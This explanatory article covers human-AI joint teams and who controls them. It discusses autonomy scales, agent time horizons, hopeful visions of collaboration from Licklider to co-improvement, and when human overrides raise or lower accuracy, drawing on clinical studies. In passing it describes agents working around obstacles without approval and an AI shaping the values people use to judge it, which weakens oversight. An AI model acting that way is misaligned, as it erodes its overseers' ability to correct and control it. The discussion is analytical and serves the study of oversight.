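# Human-AI collaboration in hopeful futures, and who keeps control of joint teams

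## Joint teams, and the ways a person can control one

In human-AI collaboration, people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems work together on the same task. For example, a radiologist reads scans alongside a program that marks suspicious areas, a translator corrects a machine's draft, or a programmer hands parts of a job to software that writes code. Psychologists, computer scientists and management scholars study how well these teams perform and who controls them. The people are usually formally in charge, but AI systems now work for longer without instruction, and it is now less clear which decisions the people still make.

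A joint team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that produce a result together. The AI system is increasingly an AI agent, which uses tools (other programs, such as a web browser or a code editor) to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no instruction between steps. A chatbot that answers a single question is not an agent, but the same language model becomes one when someone connects it to a browser and a file system and asks it for a finished report.

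### Where a team begins and ends

Joint teams fall between tools and full automation, where no person contributes after the start. Some researchers use a stricter test than the definition above. According to the summary in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), O'Neill and colleagues (2022) require at least one person and one machine agent, with roles that depend on each other. The machine must also make a considerable share of its own decisions, and its human teammates must regard it as a separate entity.

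A spelling checker fails on the last point, so it is a tool. It underlines words that it does not find in a list, the writer decides what to do about each, and nobody needs to anticipate what it will do next.

An autopilot is harder to classify. A basic one holds the heading and altitude the pilot has set, making small corrections the pilot never sees. The flight depends on both, so their roles are interdependent. Yet the autopilot has no part in deciding where the aircraft goes, and the pilot does not steer while it holds the course. It is probably best described as full automation of one narrow task within a larger job that a person still runs. A system that planned a new route around a storm and asked the pilot to approve it would not fit this description, because it would help decide where the aircraft goes.

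An agent that proposes its own plan meets all of O'Neill's conditions. An agent asked to make a website load faster, for example, may suggest replacing the database, which the person had not considered, and the person's objection then changes what the agent does. If the same person sends the same request but publishes the result unread, the software is the same, but this is automation and no longer a team. Whether a person and an agent are a team therefore depends on how they work together, and a busy person can switch to automation without noticing.

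The word "team" also does not imply equal standing. Gao and colleagues want people to lead, and they cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's concern that people could lose control of AI systems designed as "teammates".

### Four parts of control

A software engineer who looks after an online shop's refunds system might work with four coding agents. One agent rewrites the program that calculates refunds, another writes tests for it, a third looks for a fault that customers have reported, and the fourth keeps the documentation up to date. Each can change files, run programs and search the web. Some people already work this way. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October 2026, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно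 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Control over this work has four parts: setting the goal, choosing the plan, approving actions, and stopping or undoing the work. The goal might be to get refunds to customers in two days instead of five. The plan is how to reach that goal, such as by using a new payment provider or speeding up the fraud check. Approval applies to individual actions, such as a change to the live customer database. A person can also stop the agents and restore what they changed.

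A person can hold one of these kinds of control without the others, and ordinary firms often divide them among different people. A product manager sets the goal. A security officer approves or refuses changes to the database but has no say in what the firm builds. A technician on the night shift can cut off the agents' access without knowing what they are working on.

A single engineer can also have some parts of control without the others. An engineer who states the goal and leaves for lunch controls little besides the goal until he or she returns. One who approves forty commands one at a time, without having seen the plan, may find that these harmless steps add up to a redesign he or she would have refused. Being able to stop the work also does not mean being able to undo it. The engineer can restore a deleted file from a backup, but cannot recall an email that told ten thousand customers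 to expect their money on Thursday.

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. It puts the sharing of authority during the work in one category, and the built-in human power to override the machine (replacing its action with another) in a separate one. A team can therefore give the machine most decisions during the work while a person keeps the override. How much that power matters in practice depends on whether the person has effective authority, meaning actual influence over the decision, as well as formal authority, the recognised right to decide.

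### In, on and out of the loop

People most often describe a person's position in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, acts and takes in the result. With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete certain steps until a person acts. The refund agent, for instance, cannot put its new code into service until the engineer clicks to accept it. With a human on the loop, the agent puts the code into service by itself while the engineer watches and can step in. An engineer out of the loop neither accepts the code nor watches the agent, and learns of the change afterwards or not at all.

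These terms apply to steps more than to whole systems. The engineer can be in the loop for the database and out of it for the documentation. The terms also cover only approval and stopping, so a person whom the agents must ask before every step may still have had no part in setting the goal. Meaningful human control is a more demanding standard than being in the loop, because it also requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons.

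### Ten levels of automation

The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank offered a finer scale, with ten levels, in 1978. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts that they devised it for the remote operation of undersea vehicles. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lays out all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead.

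From level 7 upwards, the computer acts without asking, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells the person. At level 7 it always reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Level 5 clearly has a human in the loop. Level 6 is close to having a human on the loop, but the person has only thirty seconds to veto an action and can miss the chance if they aren't looking at the screen.

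A single scale assumes that every gain in automation reduces human involvement. Shneiderman, in the work that Gao and colleagues discuss, calls this oversimplified and potentially dangerous as a guide to design. He puts automation and human control on separate axes, so a system can score high on both. The engineer's agents, for example, could run thousands of tests without asking anyone and still offer a reliable way to reverse every change. Running the tests without asking would move the system up the 1978 scale, but that scale has no way to represent the ability to reverse changes.

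### Five roles for the person

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify today's agents by the role left to the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. To show that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is, they vary only the user's role and keep the agent's model, tools, computer and task the same. The task is to write a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

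As an operator, the user plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's draft plan, gives the agent the reading, keeps the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any moment. A consultant comments on a plan that the agent owns. The agent shows an approver the plan without asking for an opinion on it, and comes back only when it meets an obstacle or a step that needs permission. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

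Applied to the refunds system, the roles look like this:

| Role | What the agents do | What the engineer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Help when called on | The plan and every step in it |
| Collaborator | Draft plans and take a share of the tasks | Changes to the plan, who does what, when to take over |
| Consultant | Plan and carry out the work, asking for advice | What advice to give, which changes to request, when to pause |
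| Approver | Work alone until they reach a blocker or a step that needs permission | Yes or no at that step, and which steps need permission |
| Observer | Everything, including finding ways round obstacles | Whether to switch the agents off |

Across these roles, users lose some of the four parts of control before others. The user always sets the goal, because a user is by definition whoever makes the request. Control over the plan is lost first. The collaborator can rewrite the plan, the consultant can only ask for changes, and the approver can only see it. Approval is then limited to selected steps and finally removed. The observer can still stop the system, but only by shutting everything down, and cannot correct anything.

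The steps between roles in the scheme are not equally large. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that needs one simple approval before it can earn money on its own, and judge it about as risky as an agent that needs none. A "user" in their sense may also be an AI agent, so if the engineer instructs one lead agent, which then directs the other three, an AI could approve a database change instead of the engineer.

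### How long a task an agent can finish

The later roles made little sense while AI systems could manage only short tasks. A common yardstick for the change is the 50% time horizon, which the research organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, lets an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

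P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is one half.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't imply that an agent has an even chance of success on every task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

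GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes in the table METR published with *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take that number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is this wide because METR's test suite contains few tasks that long. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite can therefore measure horizons only up to about 12 hours, and measurements near that limit are rough.

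The growth is real, but the multiple overstates it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

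Figures from everyday work are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time as about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about 9 minutes inside Google. On METR's chart, the 80% figure for Mythos Preview is 4 hours. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the material and uses tasks with clear success criteria.

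In November, METR released a further assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's updated time horizon plot includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. When models designed evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

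Even on the cautious figures, the person's day changes. With a three-minute task, the engineer asks for a few lines of code, reads them and decides what comes next, so the engineer stays in control of the plan. A task that would take a person a day involves hundreds of choices, many of which nobody could list at the start. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that each result changes what an agent does next, so agreeing on a plan in the morning does not settle what the agent will be doing by noon.

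The engineer could still insist on discussing every turn, however capable the agents are, and for the code that moves customers' money that may well be worth the delay. But four agents stand idle while one person reads, and as they become able to finish longer tasks, the wait holds up more work.

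## Why hopeful futures rest on collaboration

Waiting for a person makes sense if that person's contribution is worth the delay. Many hopeful accounts of the future assume it will be, and this assumption is much older than AI agents.

### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider used the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it as a model for how he hoped people and computers would come to depend on each other. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp's larva feeds inside the tree. At the time, using a computer meant handing over a finished program and waiting for the printout.

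Licklider expected people to set the goals, supply the motivation, think of hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge what the computer produced, and deal with rare situations that no program covered. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model, test it against data, run simulations and plot the graphs. It could also evaluate a proposed course of action if there was enough data for a statistical analysis, but it would come second to people in diagnosis and in recognising patterns.

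He had some evidence for this split, though only from his own work. In 1957 he tracked his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. To compare six sets of measurements of how well listeners understand speech through noise, he spent several hours converting them to a common form and a few seconds reading off the answer. If a computer had done all of that preparation instantly, he could have done nearly seven times as much thinking in a day.

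Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, and he was willing to concede that they would dominate thinking in the distant future. A study group working for the Air Force had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military importance before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it, though he said the 15 might be 10 or 500. He also qualified his statement that people would set the goals with the words "at least in the early years".

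He also refused to call it symbiosis when the operators of some large automated systems in the 1950s mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines." An engineer whom the refund agents call only to get past a login check is in much the same position, because the engineer is needed but makes no decisions.

A computer in 1960 was too fast and too expensive to sit idle between one person's requests, so Licklider wanted many people to share it. That arrangement has also reversed since then, with several agents now sharing one person's time.

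### Engelbart's architect

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart (1962) turned a similar hope into a research programme. He wanted to make people better at approaching, understanding and solving complex problems. He thought this meant improving the whole system of a trained person and their artifacts, language and methods of working. A better computer would therefore achieve little unless people also learned new ways of thinking and working with it.

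His main illustration is an architect who designs a building on a screen with help from a computer "clerk". The architect chooses the layout, the wall thickness and the building's position on the hillside. The clerk redraws the view, looks up catalogue information and calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, but it never proposes a building. Because the architect sets the goal, makes the plan and can change anything on the screen, he is an operator in Feng and colleagues' terms.

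Engelbart's strategy was to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to pursue the next ones. He recommended starting with computer programming, because better programmers could build better aids for everyone, including themselves. Some current proposals for AI research follow the same strategy.

Both men compared the team with a person working alone. Licklider predicted in his summary that the partnership would do intellectual work much better than "man alone", and Engelbart measured progress by what the person could now understand and solve. They were predicting what this report calls augmentation, and they were right, since few architects would go back to paper. Neither needed to claim that the team would beat the computer alone, because no computer of the 1960s could design a building. That comparison became important only when AI systems began to finish whole jobs.

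### What people do in the current visions

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed, runs as millions of copies, and can spend weeks on a task. He thinks it could defeat most diseases within five to ten years. People have quite different roles in different parts of the essay.

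In biology, Amodei puts AI in charge of the work and rejects the idea of it as a tool for analysing data. His "virtual biologist" designs experiments and runs them by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students. This reverses Licklider's division of labour, because the machine forms the hypotheses and people help to test them. Amodei is more cautious about the courts. He proposes that AI could work alongside judges to help them make decisions, and says he is not suggesting that it should literally replace them.

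Amodei expects people to remain useful in the economy for a while. If AI does 90% of a job, a person can spend all day on the other 10% and complete up to ten times as many jobs. Even if AI becomes better at everything, people can still have a comparative advantage, so it makes economic sense to leave some tasks to them and use expensive AI for what it does best. But in the long run, he expects AI to become so cheap and broadly effective that this argument no longer applies, and he says society will then have to discuss how to organise the economy. His concession is close to Licklider's, though he has a much shorter period in mind.

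In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes his earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation that had reached adulthood and dealt with the risks. He now says it is deeply unclear whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will give them. His doubt is about people as well as AI, because keeping people in charge helps only if they use their authority well.

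Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, begins with the risks in his case for "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc. He calls for faster work on technologies that protect people without concentrating power, such as vaccines, secure software and tools that help communities find points of agreement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*, he was responding to Marc Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto, and argued that technology is often great for humanity but AI could be an exception.

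Buterin wants AI tools that involve people throughout the work. Many image generators take one instruction and do the rest. He would prefer a program in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a draft. He thinks this could also be safer, since people who give feedback at each step have less reason to hand the high-level planning to the AI.

Buterin does not believe that such tools will be enough, however. If an AI can think a thousand times faster than people, no group of people using tools with their hands will keep up with it. He proposes changing people themselves, first with brain-computer interfaces, which could cut the delay between a person and a machine from seconds to milliseconds, and later perhaps by uploading minds to computers. Of the current visions, his is the most direct attempt to stop Licklider's interim from ending, but it would also require people to change the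 most. He acknowledges that some of these steps are irreversible and could give powerful people a further advantage. It is also hard to know how much of what human control was meant to protect would survive such changes. In 2026 he restated the aim as a future in which AI does not push people into retirement and no human power structure permanently strips other people of power.

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, extend the idea of "symbiosis" from work to values. They think imposing human values on a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human thinking in nearly every field, will not be enough. In their view, people and AI should shape the values of a shared society together, and human values should adapt too. People would still make the final decision, so of the four parts of control, they would keep approval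 and share the choice of goals with AI. But if the AI has helped to shape the values by which people judge its proposals, their approval is a weaker check than it appears.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect slower and more ordinary change. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI systems, which includes specifying what the systems should do and monitoring whether they do it. People would supervise more and do less of the work directly, somewhat like machine operators after the Industrial Revolution. They will have time to learn this job only if AI spreads through the economy as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

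The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson do not think the market will produce good partnerships by itself. In arguing for "pro-worker" AI, they say developers can design systems that let people take on more expert tasks, or systems that replace them. For example, a system could help an electrician diagnose an unfamiliar fault, or reduce the electrician to following instructions. They argue that firms have too much reason to choose replacement, partly because the American tax code favours equipment over labour, and that governments should correct this. Whether a team of people and AI does better than AI alone therefore depends partly on what developers try to build.

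### Co-improvement

The most explicit recent proposal for collaboration concerns AI research itself. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, argue that developers should build AI that is good at doing research with people, so that each makes the other more capable. They oppose trying to build AI that improves itself without people.

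Some AI self-improvement is already routine. Training automatically adjusts the numbers inside a model, and some models now generate their own training data or grade their own answers. A more advanced system would also redesign its own architecture, rewrite its own code and produce a more capable successor. Weston and Foerster regard this last stage as theoretical. They want people to remain part of the process as AI takes on more of these jobs.

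Suppose a model often gives wrong answers about drug doses. A research team has to notice the failure, decide what a good answer would look like, and build a test for it. The team then thinks of possible remedies, such as different training data, and designs an experiment to show which one works. It runs the experiment, studies the remaining errors, and starts again. In co-improvement, people and AI share all these steps. They also work together on safety methods, the values the model should follow, computing systems, and writing up the results.

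Weston and Foerster think developers should train AI directly for research collaboration. AI became better at coding after companies put a lot of effort into it, so Weston and Foerster propose new benchmarks (standard tests) for research collaboration, and training data and methods to raise the scores. They want better research, not just more papers, so they contrast their approach with "AI scientist" systems that produce whole papers automatically.

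Supporters of human-AI collaboration claim that it is both faster and safer. These claims need different evidence, and one could be true even if the other is false.

#### The claim that co-improvement is faster

Weston and Foerster argue that collaboration would speed up research because people and AI are currently good at different things, and AI is not yet ready to do all the research itself. They point out that each major advance in AI so far, such as the combination of the ImageNet image collection with the AlexNet neural network, took human researchers a great deal of work and many dead ends. A team that combined human and machine strengths should find the next advance sooner.

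The failures of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks are some evidence that the agents need help, but they don't show that help from people is the fastest way to improve them. Weston and Foerster's position paper has no experiment comparing a joint team with an autonomous system on the same research problem. Their historical examples come from a time when AI could not do research, so nobody could have made that comparison then. And if AI gets better at whatever developers train it for, training it to do research alone should also work.

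The more serious objection is that the claim will stop being true as AI systems improve. If a researcher spends one day reviewing an AI system's plan and prevents three days of useless experiments, the team saves two days. But if a later system makes better plans and would have wasted only half a day, the same review slows the project by half a day, even if the researcher is right about everything.

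Weston and Foerster's own predictions largely support this objection. They expect AI to surpass people on all measures of task performance by a large margin, and they expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. If their method is as fast as they hope, it will stop being the fastest method sooner. They could reply that the research done before then will shape whatever comes later. That is a reasonable defence of collaboration now, but afterwards a laboratory could not justify keeping its researchers involved on grounds of speed.

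#### The claim that co-improvement is safer

Weston and Foerster argue that collaboration is safer, whether or not it is faster, because people who take part at every step have more chances to notice that the research is heading somewhere harmful and change its direction. An autonomous system told to "solve AI" might pursue a goal that leaves out what people need. Weston and Foerster also expect collaboration to bring more transparency, and they hope that AI could help researchers find flaws in its own design. They suggest that an AI with superhuman skill in machine learning theory might make it possible to prove that a system is safe.

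These benefits could continue after people have become the slowest part of the team. But a chance to steer is useful only if people can tell when they need to. If the AI picks the problem, writes the test and interprets the result, a researcher who agrees at each step may not have changed anything. Co-improvement is meant to speed up both AI capabilities and safety research, so it could also make AI more capable before safety research is ready.

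While the team is both faster and safer, a laboratory does not have to choose between speed and safety. Once the person's contribution takes more time than it saves, the laboratory has to decide how much delay it will accept for safety, and a competitor may decide to accept none. Weston and Foerster say that people should always be a "necessary" part of decisions. If they mean that the work will go worse without people, this conflicts with their own forecast. They may instead mean that people ought to be involved even when the work would go faster without them, but that is a choice, and someone will have to accept the delay.

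### Hope without teamwork

A hopeful future could also be one in which people limit AI to tools instead of working with it as a team. A biologist might use a program such as AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape, while governments prevent anyone from building a system that could run the whole laboratory. People would stay in charge because no AI system would be capable of replacing them, but they would give up any discoveries that more capable systems could have made.

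Buterin has considered a version of this, in which countries ban research on extremely advanced AI, perhaps with an exception for medicine. In nine small Twitter polls, he asked whether people would prefer a ten-year delay for everyone or a single group with a ten-year lead. A majority chose the delay in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven. The polls are weak evidence of how many people would accept a permanent limit, because the respondents were whoever happened to see them and the alternative was a monopoly.

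Enforcement is the main difficulty. Buterin expects someone to eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government can find every small group with a few powerful chips. A temporary limit might be more practical. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025) describes his later proposal for a worldwide "soft pause" in industrial computing hardware that could cut available computing power by 90–99%.

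The other alternative hands most decisions to a benevolent AI. The best-known example is the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels, where people live in comfort and freedom while vastly intelligent "Minds" run nearly everything. Amodei admires the Culture's values, and one of the possible economies he lists is similar to the Culture's. AI systems would run a capitalist economy among themselves and give people resources based on what the systems judge worth rewarding. He says that this judgment would ultimately derive from human values and that all such ideas could have serious problems.

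A supporter of this future can argue that if an AI knows how to prevent a famine and cares about the people in danger, more people die each day it waits for a committee. This argument depends on the AI having the right values and keeping them. If its values turn out to be slightly wrong, people who have handed over the decisions may have no way to regain control. Buterin objects to this future even if it goes well, because he does not want a universe in which people are pets.

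Many hopeful accounts rely on collaboration because it seems to offer people both the discoveries that advanced AI makes possible and the power to correct mistakes. People would give up those discoveries in the tools-only future, and they would lose the power to correct mistakes to the benevolent AI. Whether collaboration can provide both depends on claims that seldom appear together in these accounts.

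### The argument in four premises

Put together, the claims form an argument with four premises:

1. Joint teams do better than AI alone.
2. Being needed gives people influence.
3. People who hold the right to decide do in fact decide.
4. Futures in which people decide go better than futures in which they do not.

If all four are true, firms and governments have a practical reason to keep people in their teams. Because those people are needed, they have the leverage to keep their formal authority. This gives them effective authority, and the world goes better as a result.

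Any of the four can fail while the others hold. The online shop might process refunds better without its engineer. It might need a person to pass an identity check but be able to hire anyone to do it, so the person would have no influence over anything else. The engineer might have the right to refuse every change but approve them all without reading them. Or the engineer might read everything carefully and still choose a system that makes customers wait for weeks.

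The first premise requires the team to beat the AI working alone. The many cases in which a person with AI beats a person without it do not establish that. For a while, teams of people and chess computers did beat computers playing alone, which is why they became a favourite example. The premise requires people to improve the result only on the tasks where influence matters.

### Collaboration that wins and collaboration that people choose

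The argument for collaboration has two versions, which fail in different circumstances. In the performance version, people and AI work together because they do better than AI alone. A shop that dismissed its engineer would lose money, so nobody has to persuade it to keep one. In the choice version, people keep a human on the team for safety or dignity, even where AI alone would perform better.

A little notation makes the difference clearer. Let *J* be the value of what the joint team produces, after subtracting the cost of the person's time and of any delay. Let *A* be the value of what the AI produces alone, after its own costs, and let *v* be the extra value that people place on having a person in charge. The performance version applies when

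*J* > *A*

The choice version applies when *J* is no greater than *A*, but

*J* + *v* > *A*

Choosing collaboration then costs *A* − *J*. If the refund agents alone would be worth £100,000 a year to the shop, and the agents with an engineer are worth £80,000, keeping the engineer costs £20,000 a year. That is worth paying if the protection against a serious error, plus any other value people see in human control, is worth more than £20,000 a year.

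| Premise | Performance version | Choice version |
|---|---|---|
| Joint teams do better than AI alone | Needed | Not needed |
| Being needed gives people influence | Needed | Not needed, but laws, contracts or custom must protect people's place instead |
| People who hold the right to decide do in fact decide | Needed | Needed |
| Futures in which people decide go better | Needed | Needed if the reason is safety; partly built in if the reason is dignity |

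Both versions need people to actually make the decisions. An engineer who approves everything unread adds no safety, and there is not much dignity in it either. The last premise works differently for the two reasons behind the choice version. Someone who wants human control for safety predicts that it will prevent disasters, and evidence could show that it doesn't. Someone who values self-government for its own sake already counts it as part of a good future and may accept somewhat slower medical progress to keep it, though even they would probably limit what they gave up for it.

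The choice version avoids the two premises that improving AI puts most at risk, but it raises the problem of who pays. The shop pays the £20,000, while much of the benefit may go to customers whose money an error would have lost. A rival that dismisses its engineer can charge less. The shop can keep its engineer if customers will pay more for human control, or if the law requires its rivals to keep one too. The same applies to a laboratory that keeps researchers involved after they start to slow it down.

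Most of the visions combine the two versions. Amodei relies on performance when he says that people will stay useful in the economy for a time, but his reluctance to replace judges looks more like a choice. Buterin and Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson hope to keep the performance version true, Buterin by making people more capable and the other three by changing what developers build. The speed that Weston and Foerster's proposal promises is a performance argument, but the safety it promises can support the choice version even after the speed advantage has gone. Licklider offered only the performance version, which he guessed would hold for 15 years.

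If AI alone improves faster than joint teams do, *J* falls below *A* and the gap then widens. From that point, people would have to choose collaboration even though AI alone does better, and each further improvement in AI would increase how much performance they give up by choosing it.

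## When a person and an AI together do better than either alone

To test whether joint teams do better than AI alone, a study has to measure how well the AI does alone. Many studies only compare people given an AI system with people working without one.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 58 physicians trained to use a large language model worked through written cases. Those who could consult the model averaged 71.4%, and those with conventional resources averaged 42.6%. The model working alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians using it, which weakens the trial as an argument for collaboration.

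An earlier trial also found that AI alone scored higher than physicians using it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), reports that physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Training may explain why physicians in the later trial gained so much more from using AI.

A JAMA article from August 2026, which epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises, raises the possibility that a physician's supervision of AI sometimes makes the result less accurate. That possibility is awkward for the medical profession, because the American College of Physicians holds that AI should support physicians' judgment and not displace it.

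### Augmentation and synergy

Augmentation means that the team does better than the person:

team's score > person's score

Synergy means that the team does better than both of its members:

team's score > the higher of the person's score and the AI's score

The physicians in the first trial had augmentation without synergy. This is easy to achieve when the AI is much stronger than the person. Suppose a person gets 60 questions out of 100 right and an AI gets 90. If the person tosses a coin to choose between their answers to each question, the team will get about 75 right. That is a large augmentation, even though the person used no judgment in choosing between the answers.

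Synergy is also slightly different from what the first premise needs. If the person scores 90, the team 85 and the AI 60, the team beats the AI alone, but the sensible choice is to leave the AI out. Experiments also usually score the answers without accounting for the time people spend on them. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which a language model with European clearance for medical use did not make diagnoses more accurate but reduced the time per case. A clinic might well want the model for the time it saves.

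### When overrides help

In many joint teams the AI proposes an answer and the person either accepts or overrides it. Suppose each question has one right answer and the AI finds it with probability *p*. The person corrects a share *c* of the AI's errors. The person also spoils a share *w* of its right answers, by replacing them with wrong ones. The probability that the team is right is then

*p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

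The first part covers the right answers that the person leaves alone, and the second covers the errors that the person corrects. The team beats the AI if the total is greater than *p*, which happens when the person corrects more answers than he or she spoils:

(1 − *p*)*c* > *pw*

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*w* gives

*c*/*w* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the AI gives for every wrong one. It is 4 for an AI that is right 80% of the time, 9 at 90%, and 99 at 99%.

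Take a reviewer who catches 40% of the AI's errors and spoils only 5% of its right answers. Over 1,000 cases, the results are as follows:

| AI alone: right answers | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Team: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 80 | 40 | 840 |
| 900 | 40 | 45 | 895 |
| 990 | 4 | about 50 | about 945 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows, but a better AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. The reviewer therefore adds 40 right answers in the first row and removes about 45 in the last. This reviewer's ratio of *c* to *w* is 8, so the review starts to lower accuracy once the AI is right more than about 89% of the time. To improve on an AI that is right 99% of the time while still catching 40% of its errors, the reviewer could spoil no more than about one right answer in 250.

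In practice, *c* and *w* will change as the AI improves. Its remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would lower *c*, or the reviewer may learn to step in only when certain, which would lower *w*. If the reviewer never steps in, the team scores exactly what the AI would have scored alone, but the firm still pays the reviewer.

The calculation also treats every error as equally bad, which is often wrong. In the last row, the reviewer spoils about 12 answers for each one corrected, so the review is still worthwhile if the average error caught would have done more than about 12 times as much harm as the average error introduced. At the online shop, an engineer who wrongly holds up a good change delays some refunds by a day, while one who stops a bad change may keep thousands of customers from losing money. Having a person review a few dangerous actions is therefore easier to justify than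 having a person review everything.

### Seven clinical studies and the "dominance trap"

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reach the same condition from a more general starting point. They look at decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a lesion. The person and the AI each give an answer, and someone or something combines the two into a final decision. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which makes eight possible patterns.

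Campagner and colleagues prove that if a team always keeps an answer on which the person and the AI agree, it has synergy, meaning it does better than either alone, exactly when two conditions hold. The first, Human Correction, is that when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right. The second, Algorithmic Correction, is that when the final decision follows the AI against the person, the person is wrong more often than right.

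The proof assumes that the team always keeps an answer the person and the AI agree on. The team can then differ from the AI only when it chooses the person's answer in a disagreement. It scores higher than the AI if those choices are right more often than wrong, which is Human Correction. The same reasoning with the roles swapped shows when the team beats the person. Human Correction is therefore the override condition in another form, and it alone determines whether there is synergy when the AI is more accurate than the person.

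Campagner and colleagues then went back to seven clinical studies. In all of them clinicians first made their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. Because the studies recorded each step, it is possible to count how often the clinicians' final decisions corrected an AI error or spoiled a right answer:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | AI errors corrected | Right AI answers spoiled |
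|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |

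All seven teams did better than the clinicians alone, but only the last three had synergy. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and Human Correction did not hold. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They argue that a strong AI can keep people from making the corrections required for synergy, because people come to rely on it and miss the unusual cases where it is wrong.

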